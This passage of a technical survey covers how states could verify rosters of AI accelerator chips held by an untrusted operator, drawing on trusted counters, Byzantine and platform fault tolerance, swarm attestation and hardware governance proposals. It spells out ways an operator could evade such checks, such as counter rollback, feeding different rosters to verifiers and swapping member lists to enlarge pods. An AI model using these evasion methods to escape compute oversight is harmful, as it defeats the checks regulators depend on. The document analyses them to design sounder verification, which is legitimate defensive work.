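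Veronese and colleagues describe the trusted component as an additional point of failure. They consider it a disadvantage mainly where an attacker has physical access to a machine, because protecting hardware from physical attack is "at best complicated". An operator of AI chips has physical access to every chip it owns. Chun and colleagues were more optimistic, and thought that attacks on tamper-resistant hardware would cost too much to be realistic in most situations. Lawniczak and Distler (2025), in *Hard Shell, Reliable Core*, add that protocols that rely on trusted components are hard to adapt to a different threat, because the division between trusted and untrusted parts is built into their design.

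A cluster may also contain older accelerators without counters. Wen, Li and colleagues (2027), in *Breaking Fault Lines*, a paper for a conference in April 2027, work out the exact limit under partial synchrony when only m of n machines have trusted hardware:

f < max(n/3, m/2)

| Chips with a counter, out of 1,000 | Liars the group can tolerate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 333 |
| 600 | 333 |
| 700 | 349 |
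| 800 | 399 |
| 1,000 | 499 |

Giving counters to up to two thirds of the chips doesn't increase the number of liars the group can survive, although it can make the protocol faster. An attacker can still find enough chips without counters to put in the middle and have them sign contradictory statements for the two sides.

### Restarting with old state

A counter prevents double signing only if it never goes back, and an operator can switch a chip off whenever it likes. Suppose the protected part keeps its counter in memory that loses its contents without power. Before shutting down it encrypts its state and gives the host a copy to store. When it restarts, it can tell that the copy is genuine but not that it is the latest one. An operator could then proceed as follows:

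1. Save a copy when the counter stands at 56.
2. Have the chip sign a roster as number 57 for one verifier.
3. Cut the power, restart the chip and hand back the old copy.
4. Have the chip sign a different roster as number 57 for another verifier.

In this rollback attack, both signatures are valid under the same key, and nobody has broken into the chip. Wen and colleagues leave the attack out of their model, reasoning that separate mechanisms can keep the state current. That is reasonable when designing a protocol, but a chip held by a hostile operator needs one of those mechanisms from the start.

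TrInc keeps the counter in permanent memory inside the device. The device stores each new certificate before it advances the counter, so that an honest user never loses a certificate that others will ask for. If the power failed between those two steps, the counter would still have its old value, and the user could get a second certificate for the same number. To prevent this, the device deletes any stored certificate with a number beyond its counter each time it starts.

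Another approach is to discard the old counter and start again with a new key. Leinweber and Hartenstein do this, and their backups deliberately leave out the key and the counter value. But messages signed with the old key may still be in transit. Suppose chip 3 restarts, and chips 1 and 2 agree to accept its new key. If one of chip 3's old messages reaches chip 2 before this agreement and chip 1 after it, chip 2 accepts the message and chip 1 rejects it, so their records differ.

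A majority vote cannot settle which old messages count, because one honest chip may be the only one that has accepted a given message, and the majority would outvote it. Leinweber and Hartenstein conclude that in their asynchronous protocol every machine must take part in each recovery. An operator could then prevent any restarted chip from rejoining by blocking one other chip's messages.

A single verifier can guard against rollback more easily, because it can record the last counter value it received from each chip and reject any value that is not higher. Rollback is mainly a danger when two verifiers each see only part of what a chip has signed.

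### Two verifiers and two rosters

Suppose an operator sends two rival states a weekly roster of chips, which chip 1 signs. Without a counter, the operator could have chip 1 sign a roster of chips 1 to 990 for one state and a roster of chips 11 to 1,000 for the other. The states would discover this only when they compared rosters.

Now suppose chip 1 has a counter that can only increase, and the states accept the roster for week 30 only if its certificate shows that the counter moved from 29 to 30. Once chip 1 has signed one roster under that number, it cannot sign another. Neither state can hold a valid roster that differs from the other's, so each can act on its copy immediately, without exchanging messages during the week.

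The rule linking the week to the number is essential because, if any fresh number were allowed, the operator could have one list signed as number 57 and the other as number 58. A state that received only number 58 could protect itself by demanding number 57 first, as MinBFT does, but it would then have to collect everything else that chip 1 had signed with that counter.

The states also have to agree in advance on which counter the operator will use. A TrInc device can create additional counters, each with its own identity, so the operator could otherwise use counter 1 for one state and counter 2 for the other. It could also tell one state that chip 1 had burned out and that chip 2 now signs the rosters. Chun and colleagues require each machine to make its log's key and identifier known to all possible verifiers at the outset. For a roster, both states would also have to approve any change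 of signer. Agreement between two verifiers on their own machines is far easier than agreement among a thousand chips on the operator's machines.

This hardware does not make the roster complete. If chip 1 signs whatever list its host supplies, the counter ensures only that both states receive the same false list. In one respect this makes hiding chips safer for the operator, because the states can no longer find them by pooling two different lists.

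Counters do help with chips the verifier already knows. In TrInc's version of PeerReview, a system in which appointed witnesses check a machine's log, the witness sends a nonce and receives the current counter value. It then requests every entry since its last check and replays them. If chip 12's counter was at 500 in January and 900 in February, the operator has to produce 400 signed entries and cannot leave out the ones that show heavy use without being detected.

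The same check could later expose chip 995. If its hardware had to advance the counter for every hour of computation, an inspector who found the chip in a server could request the counter's current value and see that the chip had run for 4,000 hours. The inspector would first have to reach the chip, because the counter cannot prevent a host from blocking messages.

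## 2009 to 2026: failures that strike a whole platform at once

A group of 1,000 chips with trusted counters can tolerate 499 faulty members, but that tolerance offers little protection if one flaw gives the operator the keys of all 1,000. Researchers eventually responded by counting groups of machines that an attacker can compromise together, instead of single machines. They took the mathematics from earlier work that set separate limits on how many machines can lie and how many can go silent.

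### Separate limits for lies and silence

*UpRight Cluster Services* (Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues, 2009) describes a software library, UpRight, that makes ordinary data-centre services tolerate Byzantine faults. Most Byzantine protocols set a single limit, f, on the number of faulty machines, whether they send wrong messages or stop responding. UpRight instead separates omission failures, which here include crashes, from commission failures, where a machine sends something the protocol doesn't allow. With 2u + r + 1 machines, the system stays "right" (never gives contradictory results) despite up to r commission failures and any number of omission failures. It also stays "up" (keeps working whenever the network behaves well) as long as no more than u machines fail in total and no more than r of those have commission failures.

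A system needs five machines to survive two crashes, but seven to survive two machines that send false messages. If the designer expects at most two failures, only one of which involves false messages, the system needs six. *Lower Bounds for Asynchronous Consensus* (Lamport, 2002) had already given the same limit, and also noted that a system could tolerate more machines that send false messages than silent machines if safety mattered more than progress.

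For 1,000 chips, the formula allows these combinations:

| Liars tolerated without contradiction (r) | Failures tolerated without stalling (u) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 499 |
| 100 | 449 |
| 333 | 333 |
| 600 | 199 |
| 999 | 0 |

In the last row, every decision needs all 1,000 signatures, so one honest chip is enough to prevent a contradiction, but one burned-out chip stops the group. A verifier might still prefer the lower half of the table, because a high u helps only against accidents. An operator that controls the network can stall the chips whatever the value of u.

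Clement and colleagues thought that tolerating one or a few unrelated commission failures would usually be enough in a data centre. They wrote that there might be no feasible way to cope with worse cases, such as a software bug that let an intruder control every copy of a service. Identical accelerators in one building are exposed to that kind of failure.

### Platform fault tolerance

In *Pirateship*, Mishra, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) made these shared failures part of the fault model. Pirateship is a protocol for keeping a ledger, an append-only record with copies on several machines, inside trusted execution environments. Attackers have compromised all the major families of trusted hardware, and a flaw in one device often affects every device of the same type. Mishra and colleagues therefore divide the machines into platforms, which are sets of machines that an attacker may compromise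 together because they share hardware, an operator or a location.

The model, which they call platform fault tolerance, uses these quantities:

- **N** is the number of machines.
- **π_safe** is the number of compromised platforms the system can survive without contradicting itself, and **f_safe** is the number of machines in the π_safe largest platforms.
- **π_live** is the number of compromised platforms the system can survive without stalling, and **f_live** is the number of machines in the π_live largest platforms.
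- **c** is the number of crashes, anywhere in the system, that it can survive without stalling.

Their theorem states that agreement requires

N ≥ 2(c + f_live) + f_safe + 1

This is UpRight's formula with c + f_live in place of u and f_safe in place of r. The designer sets the numbers by deciding which machines could fail together and assuming that the largest such sets do, rather than by guessing how many machines might lie.

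The proof idea again relies on overlapping quorums. Write u for c + f_live.

1. Up to u machines may never answer, so the group has to be able to decide with N − u votes.
2. Suppose it has decided on one roster in this way, and somebody then proposes a different one.
3. The N − u machines voting on the second roster may include u that never heard of the first and f_safe that know about it but lie.
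4. At least one other voter must be honest and know about the first roster, so (N − u) − u − f_safe must be at least 1. Rearranging this gives the theorem.

A system needs two more machines to tolerate each additional silent machine, because silence both makes the quorum smaller and leaves more voting machines without the information they need. It needs only one more to tolerate an additional machine that sends false messages, provided it doesn't have to guarantee progress when that happens.

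In the paper's larger example, the biggest platform has three machines. If the designer wants only to prevent contradictions when one platform is compromised, f_safe is 3 and four machines are enough. If the system must also keep working after losing a platform and one separate machine crashing, f_live is 3 and c is 1, so N is 2 × (1 + 3) + 3 + 1 = 12, which can be four platforms of three machines. A decision takes eight votes, which are still available after three machines stop responding and a fourth crashes. Any two sets of eight share at least four machines, at most three of which are compromised.

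The same twelve machines give much less protection when they are grouped differently:

| Grouping | Liars if one platform falls | Silent machines tolerated | Can the group work without that platform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four platforms of 3 | 3 | 4 | Yes, and with one more crash |
| Three platforms of 4 | 4 | 3 | No |
| Two platforms of 6 | 6 | 2 | No |
| One platform of 12 | 12 | No solution | No |

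Mishra and colleagues also prove the minimum number of platforms a system needs. It needs at least π_safe + 1 to prevent contradictions, and at least 2π_live + π_safe + 1 to guarantee progress as well. To tolerate one compromised platform, it needs at least two platforms for the first guarantee and four for both.

### One platform of 1,000 chips

The 1,000 accelerators in the running example share a design, an operator and a building, so by any of the three criteria they form one platform. If that platform falls, f_safe is 1,000, and the theorem would require

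1,000 ≥ 2(c + f_live) + 1,001

This is false even if no chip ever crashes. Adding chips doesn't help, because each one adds 1 to both sides. So no agreement protocol run only among these chips can protect the roster against a compromise of the whole platform. An operator with all the keys could sign any roster it liked, and could sign different rosters for different people. The limits that Wen and colleagues found for clusters with some trusted hardware don't conflict with this, because their model assumes that nobody can extract a key from that hardware.

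If half of an operator's chips came from a second manufacturer and the two halves were independent, f_safe would be 500, and the group could also tolerate 249 silent chips. But whether they are independent is a judgement, as Mishra and colleagues acknowledge. In their tests, they counted machines with the same trusted hardware in different regions as separate platforms, partly because many attacks require physical access. An operator has physical access to both kinds of chip and can attack one after the other, so only the difference in design could make the halves independent.

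The verifier could also add a machine of its own. With N = 1,001 and f_safe = 1,000, the inequality holds, provided c and f_live are zero. Every decision would then need all 1,001 signatures, so a single dead accelerator would block the roster. The chips' votes would add nothing, since only the verifier's machine would prevent a contradiction, and the verifier could more easily write the roster alone. For the group to keep working when the whole cluster stops responding, N would have to be 3,001, with 2,001 machines outside the cluster. It makes more sense to leave the chips out of the vote and use them only as sources of signed reports.

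### States that keep the roster together

The theorem is more useful for the record keepers. Several states or institutions that don't trust one another could each run a machine in their own building, on hardware they chose, and have good reason to keep the others out.

Signal, the messaging service, already relies on a similar separation to protect the keys with which users recover their accounts. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* describes how Signal divides each secret among three types of trusted hardware on three companies' clouds. An attacker who compromises two of the three still can't reconstruct the secret, but all three have to be working before a user can recover a key. Signal divided trust this way because reliable independent organisations are difficult and expensive to find, whereas states checking one another's data centres would have them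 from the start.

Suppose states A, B, C and D keep the roster with one machine each, and want to survive the compromise of any one of them. Then f_safe and f_live are both 1, c is 0, and N is exactly 4. A roster becomes final once three states have signed it. State A hosts the cluster and wants to help its operator deceive the others:

1. A sends B a roster of chips 1 to 990 for week 30, and sends C and D a roster of chips 11 to 1,000.
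2. B signs the roster it received, while C and D sign theirs. A signs both.
3. The second roster has three signatures and becomes final. The first has only two.
4. A can't get both rosters accepted, because each would need two honest signatures and there are only three honest states, each of which signs once.

If A refuses to take part, B, C and D can finish without it. But if D's machine breaks down while A is refusing, B and C have only two signatures and must wait for D. Tolerating such a breakdown raises N to 6 if every state has one machine. Four states could also tolerate it by running three machines each, as in the twelve-machine example.

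| Record keepers, with one machine each | Signatures for a final roster | Lying keepers tolerated | Silent keepers tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

In the cheapest arrangement, shown in the top row, two states accept a roster only if both have signed it. Neither can obtain a final roster that contradicts the other's copy, but either can stop the record by withholding its signature. This may be acceptable if the roster is only a record, because both states know who refused and can treat the refusal as non-cooperation. It is much riskier if the chips stop working when their view expires, since state B could shut down state A's cluster by refusing to sign. With four keepers and three required signatures, two states would have to refuse to cause a shutdown.

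The keepers also have to count their own platforms honestly. If C and D bought their machines from the same supplier, or are allies who would lie for each other, the largest platform has two members. Four machines can then prevent contradictions only if all four must sign. The keepers would need seven machines to prevent contradictions and also continue without that pair.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *TeeDAO*, tried to manage this risk automatically with a committee of machines that use different kinds of trusted hardware. The committee votes out any machine whose hardware appears on the manufacturer's list of compromised versions. It has 3t + 1 members and tolerates t corrupted ones. The prototype used three kinds of hardware, two from Intel and one from Hygon. With only three kinds, at least one must account for more than t machines, so a flaw in that entire kind would exceed the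 limit. This agrees with the minimum of four platforms in *Pirateship*. *TeeDAO* treats each version of a hardware type separately, which helps when a flaw affects only one version.

They also assume that manufacturers eventually disclose flaws. That is reasonable for commercial services, but a state that finds a flaw in a rival's machine might keep it secret. Record keepers would therefore do better to start with independent hardware than to count on replacing flawed hardware in time.

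In Mishra and colleagues' design, a new keeper first receives the record without voting. It becomes a full member only after the leader collects enough votes from both the old group and the new one. A fifth state could therefore join the four without two different groups having authority over the roster at the same time.

### Committing first and auditing afterwards

Pirateship gives two kinds of confirmation, which differ in how much they rely on trusted hardware. A committed entry is final as long as no platform has been compromised. An audited entry stays final even if up to π_safe platforms have been. The paper illustrates this with five machines, one of which may fail by lying or falling silent:

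1. The leader sends out a batch of entries that includes a hash of the previous batch.
2. When three of the five machines have voted for the batch, it is committed.
3. Votes keep arriving. Since each batch contains the hash of the one before it, a vote for a later batch also counts for the earlier ones.
4. When four machines have signed votes for the batch, the leader includes the proof in a later batch. Once four have signed that batch too, the original batch is audited. If all five machines sign votes for the original, a single round is enough.

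The audit needs no extra messages, although the proofs take up some space in the existing ones. In tests with seven machines, Pirateship committed 345,000 transactions a second. A signed version of Raft, a common protocol for surviving crashes, committed 520,000 with five machines, the number it needs to survive the same two crashes. Pirateship's throughput was about 35 per cent lower, mostly because it sent each batch to two more machines. It reached 87 per cent of Raft's throughput when Raft also ran on seven. It also reached 88.6 per cent of the throughput of Autobahn, a Byzantine protocol that does not rely on trusted hardware. In a banking application, transfers that waited for an audit took about 1.7 times as long as those that needed only a commit.

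Mishra and colleagues also had a compromised leader send conflicting batches to two parts of the group. Both parts kept committing for a few seconds, but audits stopped because neither version could get enough votes. After four seconds without an audit, the machines replaced the leader and rolled back the conflicting entries. The system recovered about ten seconds after the attack began.

Rolling back an entry is much worse if somebody has already acted on it, for instance by accusing an operator or letting a cluster run. States that update a roster every week, or even every hour, can easily wait for the audit every time. Pirateship's fast commits are therefore of little use to them, but they would want the receipt that the audit produces, because anyone can check it. State B could use it to prove to a fifth country that the keepers had agreed on the roster for week 30.

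The record should also contain only reports the keepers have verified. In a version of Pirateship that records software releases, every machine checks each claim for itself before voting and withholds its vote if the claim breaks the rules. The four states could likewise check every chip's signature, so a dishonest leader couldn't insert chip 400 without a valid report.

Shared record-keeping would also help establish when the chips signed. Before each roll call, every state could add a fresh random number to the record, and the chips could sign a hash of all the numbers. Each state would then know that the chips had signed after it chose its own number, without trusting a single party to distribute the numbers.

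Pirateship repairs the record but doesn't try to identify who caused the trouble. *IA-CCF* (Shamis, Pietzuch and colleagues, 2021) describes a ledger designed to identify them. According to Mishra and colleagues, an auditor with this ledger can hold individual machines responsible even when more of them have misbehaved than the protocol tolerates. This matters because states may be deterred more by the prospect of signed proof of their deceit than by the risk that an attempt to alter the roster will fail.

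### Chips that never reported

A jointly kept roster has the same gap as one kept by a single verifier. If the operator withholds the reports of chips 991 to 1,000, the four states will agree on a list that omits those chips, even if every state is honest and many more join.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) dealt with a similar gap in a different setting. Their system, CORDE, lets an AI service send a user's private data to outsiders only after recording what it will send, to whom and why. A protected log can prevent the provider from deleting entries, but it can't ensure that the service writes to it. The provider could even run two genuine logs that both pass attestation, record disclosures in one and show the user the other.

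CORDE closes the gap by preventing the protected program that handles the data from releasing it until the log confirms the entry. The user can also check that the program is tied to the same log the user reads. In tests on an Nvidia H100, this added less than half a per cent to the time an AI agent took to complete its tasks.

The equivalent for a roster is the earlier rule that a chip can compute only while it holds an unexpired view that lists it. With several keepers, each chip would also have to store the keepers' public keys and reject any view without enough of their signatures, so that the operator couldn't set up a second record of its own.

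But the rule runs on the accelerators, which are still one platform. Shiina and colleagues assume that the trusted hardware is sound, and that a provider avoids misconduct that its users could detect. If an operator finds a flaw that disables the rule on every chip, the four states will still have identical copies of the roster, but the ten hidden chips can run without appearing in it. If the flaw also exposes the chips' keys, the operator can fill the roster with valid reports from chips it sold months ago.

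## 2015 to 2026: attesting large groups of devices together

Researchers also studied how thousands of cheap devices, such as factory sensors or drones, could prove that none of them was running altered software. Querying each device separately is slow when they have weak radios and small processors. In collective attestation, also called swarm attestation, the devices therefore check one another and send back a short joint answer. This resembles a roll call of a whole cluster, but it usually assumes that the devices' owner is honest and the attacker is an outsider.

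### One count for the whole group

Asokan, Brasser and colleagues (2015), in *SEDA*, presented what they believed was the first such scheme. A trusted owner installs keys and approved software on every device. When two devices become neighbours, they agree on a shared key, and each records a fingerprint of the other's approved software. With the 990 declared chips, a check would work as follows:

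1. The verifier sends a nonce to one chip, say chip 1.
2. Chip 1 contacts its neighbours, which contact theirs. Each chip treats the first neighbour it hears from as its parent and turns down later requests, so the chips form a tree and nobody counts a chip twice.
3. Each parent checks its children's software against the recorded fingerprints.
4. Each chip adds up how many chips below it were checked and how many passed, and sends both totals to its parent.
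5. Chip 1 signs the final totals and its own fingerprint. The verifier accepts only if both totals are 989, one for every chip except chip 1.

If chip 12 doesn't respond, the totals reach only 988 and the verifier rejects the whole group. Asokan and colleagues treat unresponsive devices as compromised, because an unreachable device isn't working correctly whether or not it has been compromised. An optional extension reports which devices failed.

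Devices at the same level of the tree work in parallel, so the time a check takes depends mainly on the number of levels. In simulations of a million devices with 24 MHz processors, a check took less than 1.6 seconds. When the devices formed a chain or a star instead of a tree, the time grew in proportion to their number.

SEDA assumes that attackers can change a device's software and interfere with messages, but can't open the device to extract its keys. Asokan and colleagues warn that anyone with one device's keys could forge the results for that device and every device below it. If the 990 chips form a binary tree, one of the two chips directly below chip 1 has 510 others beneath it, so an attacker with that chip's keys could forge 511 results, compared with only one under simple collection.

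*SEDA* suggests having both the parent and the grandparent check each device, which works unless an attacker has opened two neighbouring devices. An operator with all the chips in its own building would have little extra trouble opening two. *Toward a Secure and Scalable Attestation*, a conference poster, calls it unrealistic to assume that attackers of large deployments will use only software.

*SANA* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2016) proposed a scheme in which untrusted machines can merge the devices' signatures into a compact proof that anyone can check. Each device has its own key, so an attacker who extracts one key can impersonate only that device, as *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) points out. SANA suits a cluster better than SEDA does, because the operator's hosts could merge the signatures without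 being able to forge any. Its drawback is that signing is slow on small devices. On SEDA's 24 MHz processor, a signature took 347 milliseconds, compared with 0.3 milliseconds for a shared-key check.

### How much the verifier learns

*LIghtweight Swarm Attestation* (Carpent, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2017) proposed a scale, called the quality of swarm attestation, for how much a verifier learns from a group's answer. It also presented two protocols, both named LISA. The last column applies the scale to the 990 declared chips.

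| Level | What the verifier learns | Result if chip 12 has died |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Whether the whole group passed | Failed |
| Intermediate | For example, how many devices passed | 989 passed |
| List | Which devices passed | All except chip 12 |
| Full | Which devices passed and how they are connected | All except chip 12, with a map of their links |

To check a roster, the verifier needs at least a list of the individual chips. If it received only a count, the operator could sell chip 400, replace it with undeclared chip 995, and still report 990.

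The full level could help with the harder problem of missing entries. Suppose chip 990 exchanges training data with the undeclared chip 991 over a direct link, and its protected part signs a list of every chip it has exchanged data with. The operator can block chip 991's report, but chip 990's report would still reveal chip 991. The operator would have to block that report too, and the verifier is expecting it because chip 990 is declared. This works only if the chips check each other's identities and the hidden chips have direct links to declared ones. Ten hidden chips that exchanged data with declared chips only through the hosts, or not at all, would not appear on any declared chip's list. Ahmadi and colleagues reviewed 40 group attestation protocols and knew of none that reached the full level.

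For LISA, Carpent and colleagues also assume that nobody attacks the devices physically, so all devices can share one secret key that malware can't read. An operator could break this assumption by extracting the key from one chip, and could then forge responses from all 1,000, including any it had sold.

The verifier also has to know the group's size in advance, as in SEDA and the earlier agreement protocols. That size is one of the things a roster is meant to establish.

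### Treating absence as a sign of tampering

*DARPA* (Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2016) addresses physical attacks by developing a suggestion from the SEDA paper. Opening a chip to extract its keys usually means switching it off for several hours to weeks, so a device's absence may be a sign of tampering. In DARPA, every device regularly broadcasts a signed and dated message called a heartbeat. The other devices pass it on and record which devices were present, and the verifier later collects their records.

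The longest absence that can go unnoticed is

h + 2δ + t

where h is the time between heartbeats, δ is the largest difference between two clocks, and t is the longest time a message takes to cross the network. With hourly heartbeats, clocks that agree to within a second, and messages that take at most 20 seconds, this is one hour and 22 seconds. If extracting a key takes at least three hours, the chip will miss a heartbeat. The attacker can forge that heartbeat after obtaining the key, but by then the other devices have recorded the gap.

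In simulations of 1,000 devices with slow radio links, one round of heartbeats took about 13 seconds, much less than the hours an attack requires.

DARPA requires every device to have a clock that software can't change. Otherwise an attacker could use malware to slow the clocks on other devices, which would then accept a late heartbeat as punctual. Ibrahim and colleagues don't require physical protection for the clock, but the clock on a chip held by a hostile operator would need it.

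They also assume that at least one device escapes capture, because they consider an attacker who captures every device "impossible to mitigate". An outsider would struggle to seize every sensor in a factory at once, but an operator can switch off a whole cluster. A verifier could deal with this by receiving the heartbeats on its own machine, which would record the outage.

Some attacks extract keys from a running chip by measuring its power use or radiation, so the chip is never absent. Ibrahim and colleagues leave these attacks out of their model, noting that they may take only minutes. They expect somebody to notice the bulky equipment, but in an operator's data centre the people who might notice it work for the operator.

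A heartbeat rule also can't distinguish a breakdown from a removal. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that device failures, lost messages and network splits cause false alarms, which they accept to avoid missing attacks. In a large cluster, those alarms could make the method nearly useless.

If each of the 990 declared chips drops out twice a year for ordinary reasons, there will be 1,980 absences a year, or more than five a day. If the operator also takes ten chips to a laboratory that year, only one absence in 199 will involve tampering. In the lower-overhead version of DARPA, each device reports only whether any device has been missing since the last check, so a daily check would raise the alarm almost every day.

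A detailed record would show which chip was missing and for how long, but not whether it was being repaired or was being tampered with in a laboratory. Like a failure detector, the record therefore provides only grounds for suspicion.

The verifier could instead refuse to list any chip that had been away long enough for an attack, whatever the reason, until an inspector had examined it. The operator could then no longer return an altered chip to the roster by calling it repaired. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a similar protocol, SCAPI, which regularly changes the secrets devices need for attestation, so that a device that misses a change can't take part again. Under the inspection rule, honest operators would face frequent inspections, up to five a day in the example, and the inspectors would need a reliable way to recognise an altered chip.

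### Merging reports while connections change

SEDA's tree has to stay in place during a check, which is difficult for drones or vehicles. Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *PADS*, replaced the tree with a simple rule for merging lists. All the devices check their own software at a set time. Each then keeps a list with an entry for every device, exchanges it repeatedly with whichever neighbours are in range, and keeps the lower value for each entry:

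new entry = min(own entry, neighbours' entries)

In this example, 0 means compromised, 1 means healthy and 2 means unknown. Chip 3 starts with a 1 for itself and a 2 for every other chip. When it receives a message from chip 4, which has a 1 for itself, chip 3 changes its entry for chip 4 from 2 to 1 and passes the update on. Repeated messages and the order in which messages arrive don't affect the result.

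The lists are small, with two bits per device, or 250 bytes for 1,000 chips. In the earlier example, where each chip in a ring is connected to the 250 nearest chips on either side, two rounds of exchanges would bring every result to every chip. The verifier could then query any single chip.

The method is called minimum consensus, but it is weaker than the consensus that Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved impossible to guarantee. Their theorem doesn't apply because no device ever has to commit to a final list. As a result, two devices may return different lists if the verifier queries them before the results have spread.

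PADS also differs from SEDA in that a silent device remains "unknown", because it may be busy, saving power or out of range. This label is more accurate for a silent chip than "compromised", but a hostile operator would benefit from it. The verifier would need a further rule limiting how many declared chips could be unknown, and for how long.

The paper's version of PADS uses one key for all devices and does not consider physical attacks. An operator that extracted the key could enter a 1 for a chip it had sold, and the merging rule would spread the false entry through the cluster. With the codes above, the operator could also enter a 0 for a healthy chip, and no later message in that check could correct it.

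### What the 40 protocols establish

Ahmadi and colleagues found that the protocols they reviewed made such different assumptions about trust that their security was hard to compare. Some protocols relied on a trusted verifier, some allowed an untrusted one, and others had none. Most of the papers supported their security claims with proof sketches or informal arguments. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore classified the protocols by their intended guarantees.

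A protocol has weak correctness if every device it reports as healthy was healthy. Strong correctness also requires every device it reports as unhealthy to have been unhealthy. Ahmadi and colleagues tested the protocol SIMPLE+ with Tamarin, a program that checks security proofs, using a model with two devices and up to two rounds. SIMPLE+ had weak but not strong correctness against an attacker who controlled the devices' software and the network.

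This is unsurprising because SIMPLE+ counts unresponsive devices as unhealthy, and an attacker can block a healthy device's messages. A roster compiled over the operator's network also meets only the weak standard.

Almost all the protocols allow devices to be checked at different moments within a period, so malware could avoid every check by moving from device to device. Similarly, a roster compiled over a week could list 990 chips even if no more than 500 were ever switched on together. To find out how many chips are running at one time, a verifier should challenge them all at once and set a short deadline.

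### When the owner is the suspect

Most of these schemes protect an honest owner from somebody else's attacks. SEDA and DARPA exclude attacks that only block messages, on the grounds that an attacker wants to remain unnoticed. This assumption is reasonable for malware in a factory, where the owner would investigate a device that stopped responding. But an operator hiding chips benefits when they don't respond, and it controls the staff who would investigate.

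The table shows how this reversal affects the main assumptions, and what a verifier would need instead.

| Usual assumption | Problem when the operator is the suspect | What the verifier would need |
|---|---|---|
| The owner installs the keys | The operator could keep copies or register fake chips | Keys installed by a manufacturer the verifier trusts |
| The owner supplies the list of devices | The operator can leave chips out | Sales records or physical counts |
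| Attackers avoid blocking messages | The operator can gain by blocking them | A penalty when a declared chip is silent |
| Attackers can't reach every device | The operator has physical access to all of them | A separate, well-protected key in each chip |

A fresh signature from a chip whose key is safe proves as much as before, whoever owns the chip. Totals calculated by other chips are less reliable because they also depend on the keys of all those chips.

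*ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reduces how much an owner must trust the cloud service that attests their devices. Each device has a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small component that protects its keys. The TPM combines a fingerprint of the device's software with one random number from the owner and another from the cloud service. The service can check the result, and the owner can separately check that the service hasn't falsified it.

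Hsu and colleagues assume that the service follows the protocol and only tries to learn secrets, although the paper's title calls it untrusted. They fully trust the owner, who sets up every TPM.

For AI chips, the verifier could take the owner's role and the operator the cloud service's. The operator could then pass on the reports but not fake them. However, it would have no reason to follow the rest of the protocol, and ESAU offers no protection if the operator discards messages. The verifier, or a manufacturer it trusted, would also have to set up the chips before the operator received them.

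In ESAU's simulations, attesting 100,000 devices took 1.7 to 3.2 seconds, depending on the shape of the tree. Each device needed about half a second, mostly for TPM operations, which made the scheme slower than SEDA. The totals may be optimistic, because Hsu and colleagues also report 5.3 seconds for a single path with five levels. They acknowledge that when a merged report fails, it is hard to tell which device caused the failure.

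AI clusters have much less need to merge reports. On the laptop that Hsu and colleagues used, checking one signature of an older type took 0.07 milliseconds, so checking 100,000 would take about seven seconds. Even if modern signatures and certificates took ten times as long, the verifier could check every chip's report separately in a little over a minute and identify exactly which ones failed.

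## 2023 to 2026: proposals and products for attesting AI clusters

A verifier needs little computation to check a separate signed report from every chip, but valid reports don't show which chips worked together or whether any others joined them. Which chips work together depends on who controls the connections between them. Researchers have proposed building this control into AI hardware, and NVIDIA already sells GPUs that sign reports and encrypt the data they exchange. Like a membership protocol, each design must specify who proposes the list of members, who approves it, and what happens when a chip fails.

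### Pods with a fixed list

The simplest design is the fixed set, which Kulp and colleagues proposed in 2024. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the design groups chips into pods and lets each chip exchange data at high speed only with the others in its pod. Each pod's link to the outside is slow, which makes it hard to combine pods for a large training run. The chips check their firmware for changes and their pod for extra chips, and stop working if they find either.

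Nobody has settled how slow the outside link should be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions a proposal to allow less than 1 GB a second, which came out of a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which limit would stop frontier training without disrupting other heavy computing. The paper grades bandwidth limits built into the chips as speculative, the lowest of its four grades of feasibility.

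A fixed set of chips has a single view (a numbered member list) for its whole life. Whoever assembles the pod proposes the view, and whoever issues the permissions approves it. The chips never have to agree on a change in membership, so the 1996 theorem on the impossibility of group membership doesn't affect them.

Nobody can replace a broken chip in a fixed set. If 5 per cent of chips fail for good each year, about a third of eight-chip pods will lose at least one member in the first year, and about 70 per cent will within three years. O'Gara and colleagues see this as a particular difficulty for fixed sets, and leave open whether operators could securely update the list of permitted chips to replace broken ones.

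Membership theory suggests how an operator could use updates to enlarge a pod, and suggests a partial remedy. Suppose a regulator has signed a list of a pod's members, chips 1 to 8. The operator falsely reports that chip 8 has failed, and the regulator signs a second list with chip 1001 in its place. The operator delivers the new list to chips 1 to 4 and chip 1001, but not to chips 5 to 8. Chips 1 to 4 now exchange data with chip 1001, while chips 5 to 7 still exchange data with chip 8. Chips 1 to 7 are on both lists, so they still accept one another. The pod now has nine working members, and the operator can add another with each false report.

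View synchrony suggests a fix. Each chip could send its list number when it contacts another chip and refuse any partner whose number differs. Chips 1 to 4 and chip 1001 would then form one group of five, and chips 5 to 8 a separate group of four. If lists also expired, the group of four would have to accept the new list or stop. The regulator wouldn't need to know whether chip 8 had failed, because no pod would accept it again without new permission. The chips would need a protected counter for the list number to prevent the operator from restoring an old list.

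### Limits on partners

The adjustable cap has no shared list. The operator proposes a connection by plugging in a cable, and each chip approves or refuses the new partner, up to a maximum number of partners. A broken chip is easy to replace because each of its partners has a free place for the new one.

The chips need a rule for when a partner's place becomes free. If a chip drops a partner as soon as that partner stops responding, the operator could connect the chip to 500 others in the morning and a different 500 in the afternoon without exceeding a cap of 500. Counting every partner from the past month would prevent this, but honest operators would then use up places whenever they replaced broken hardware.

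Lowering the cap is harder than raising it. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chips periodically check the cap and cut connections if it has fallen, but an operator has no reason to pass on a message that lowers it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about switching chips off remotely, and concludes that only an expiring licence is reliable. Similarly, a cap would have to expire and fall back to a low default.

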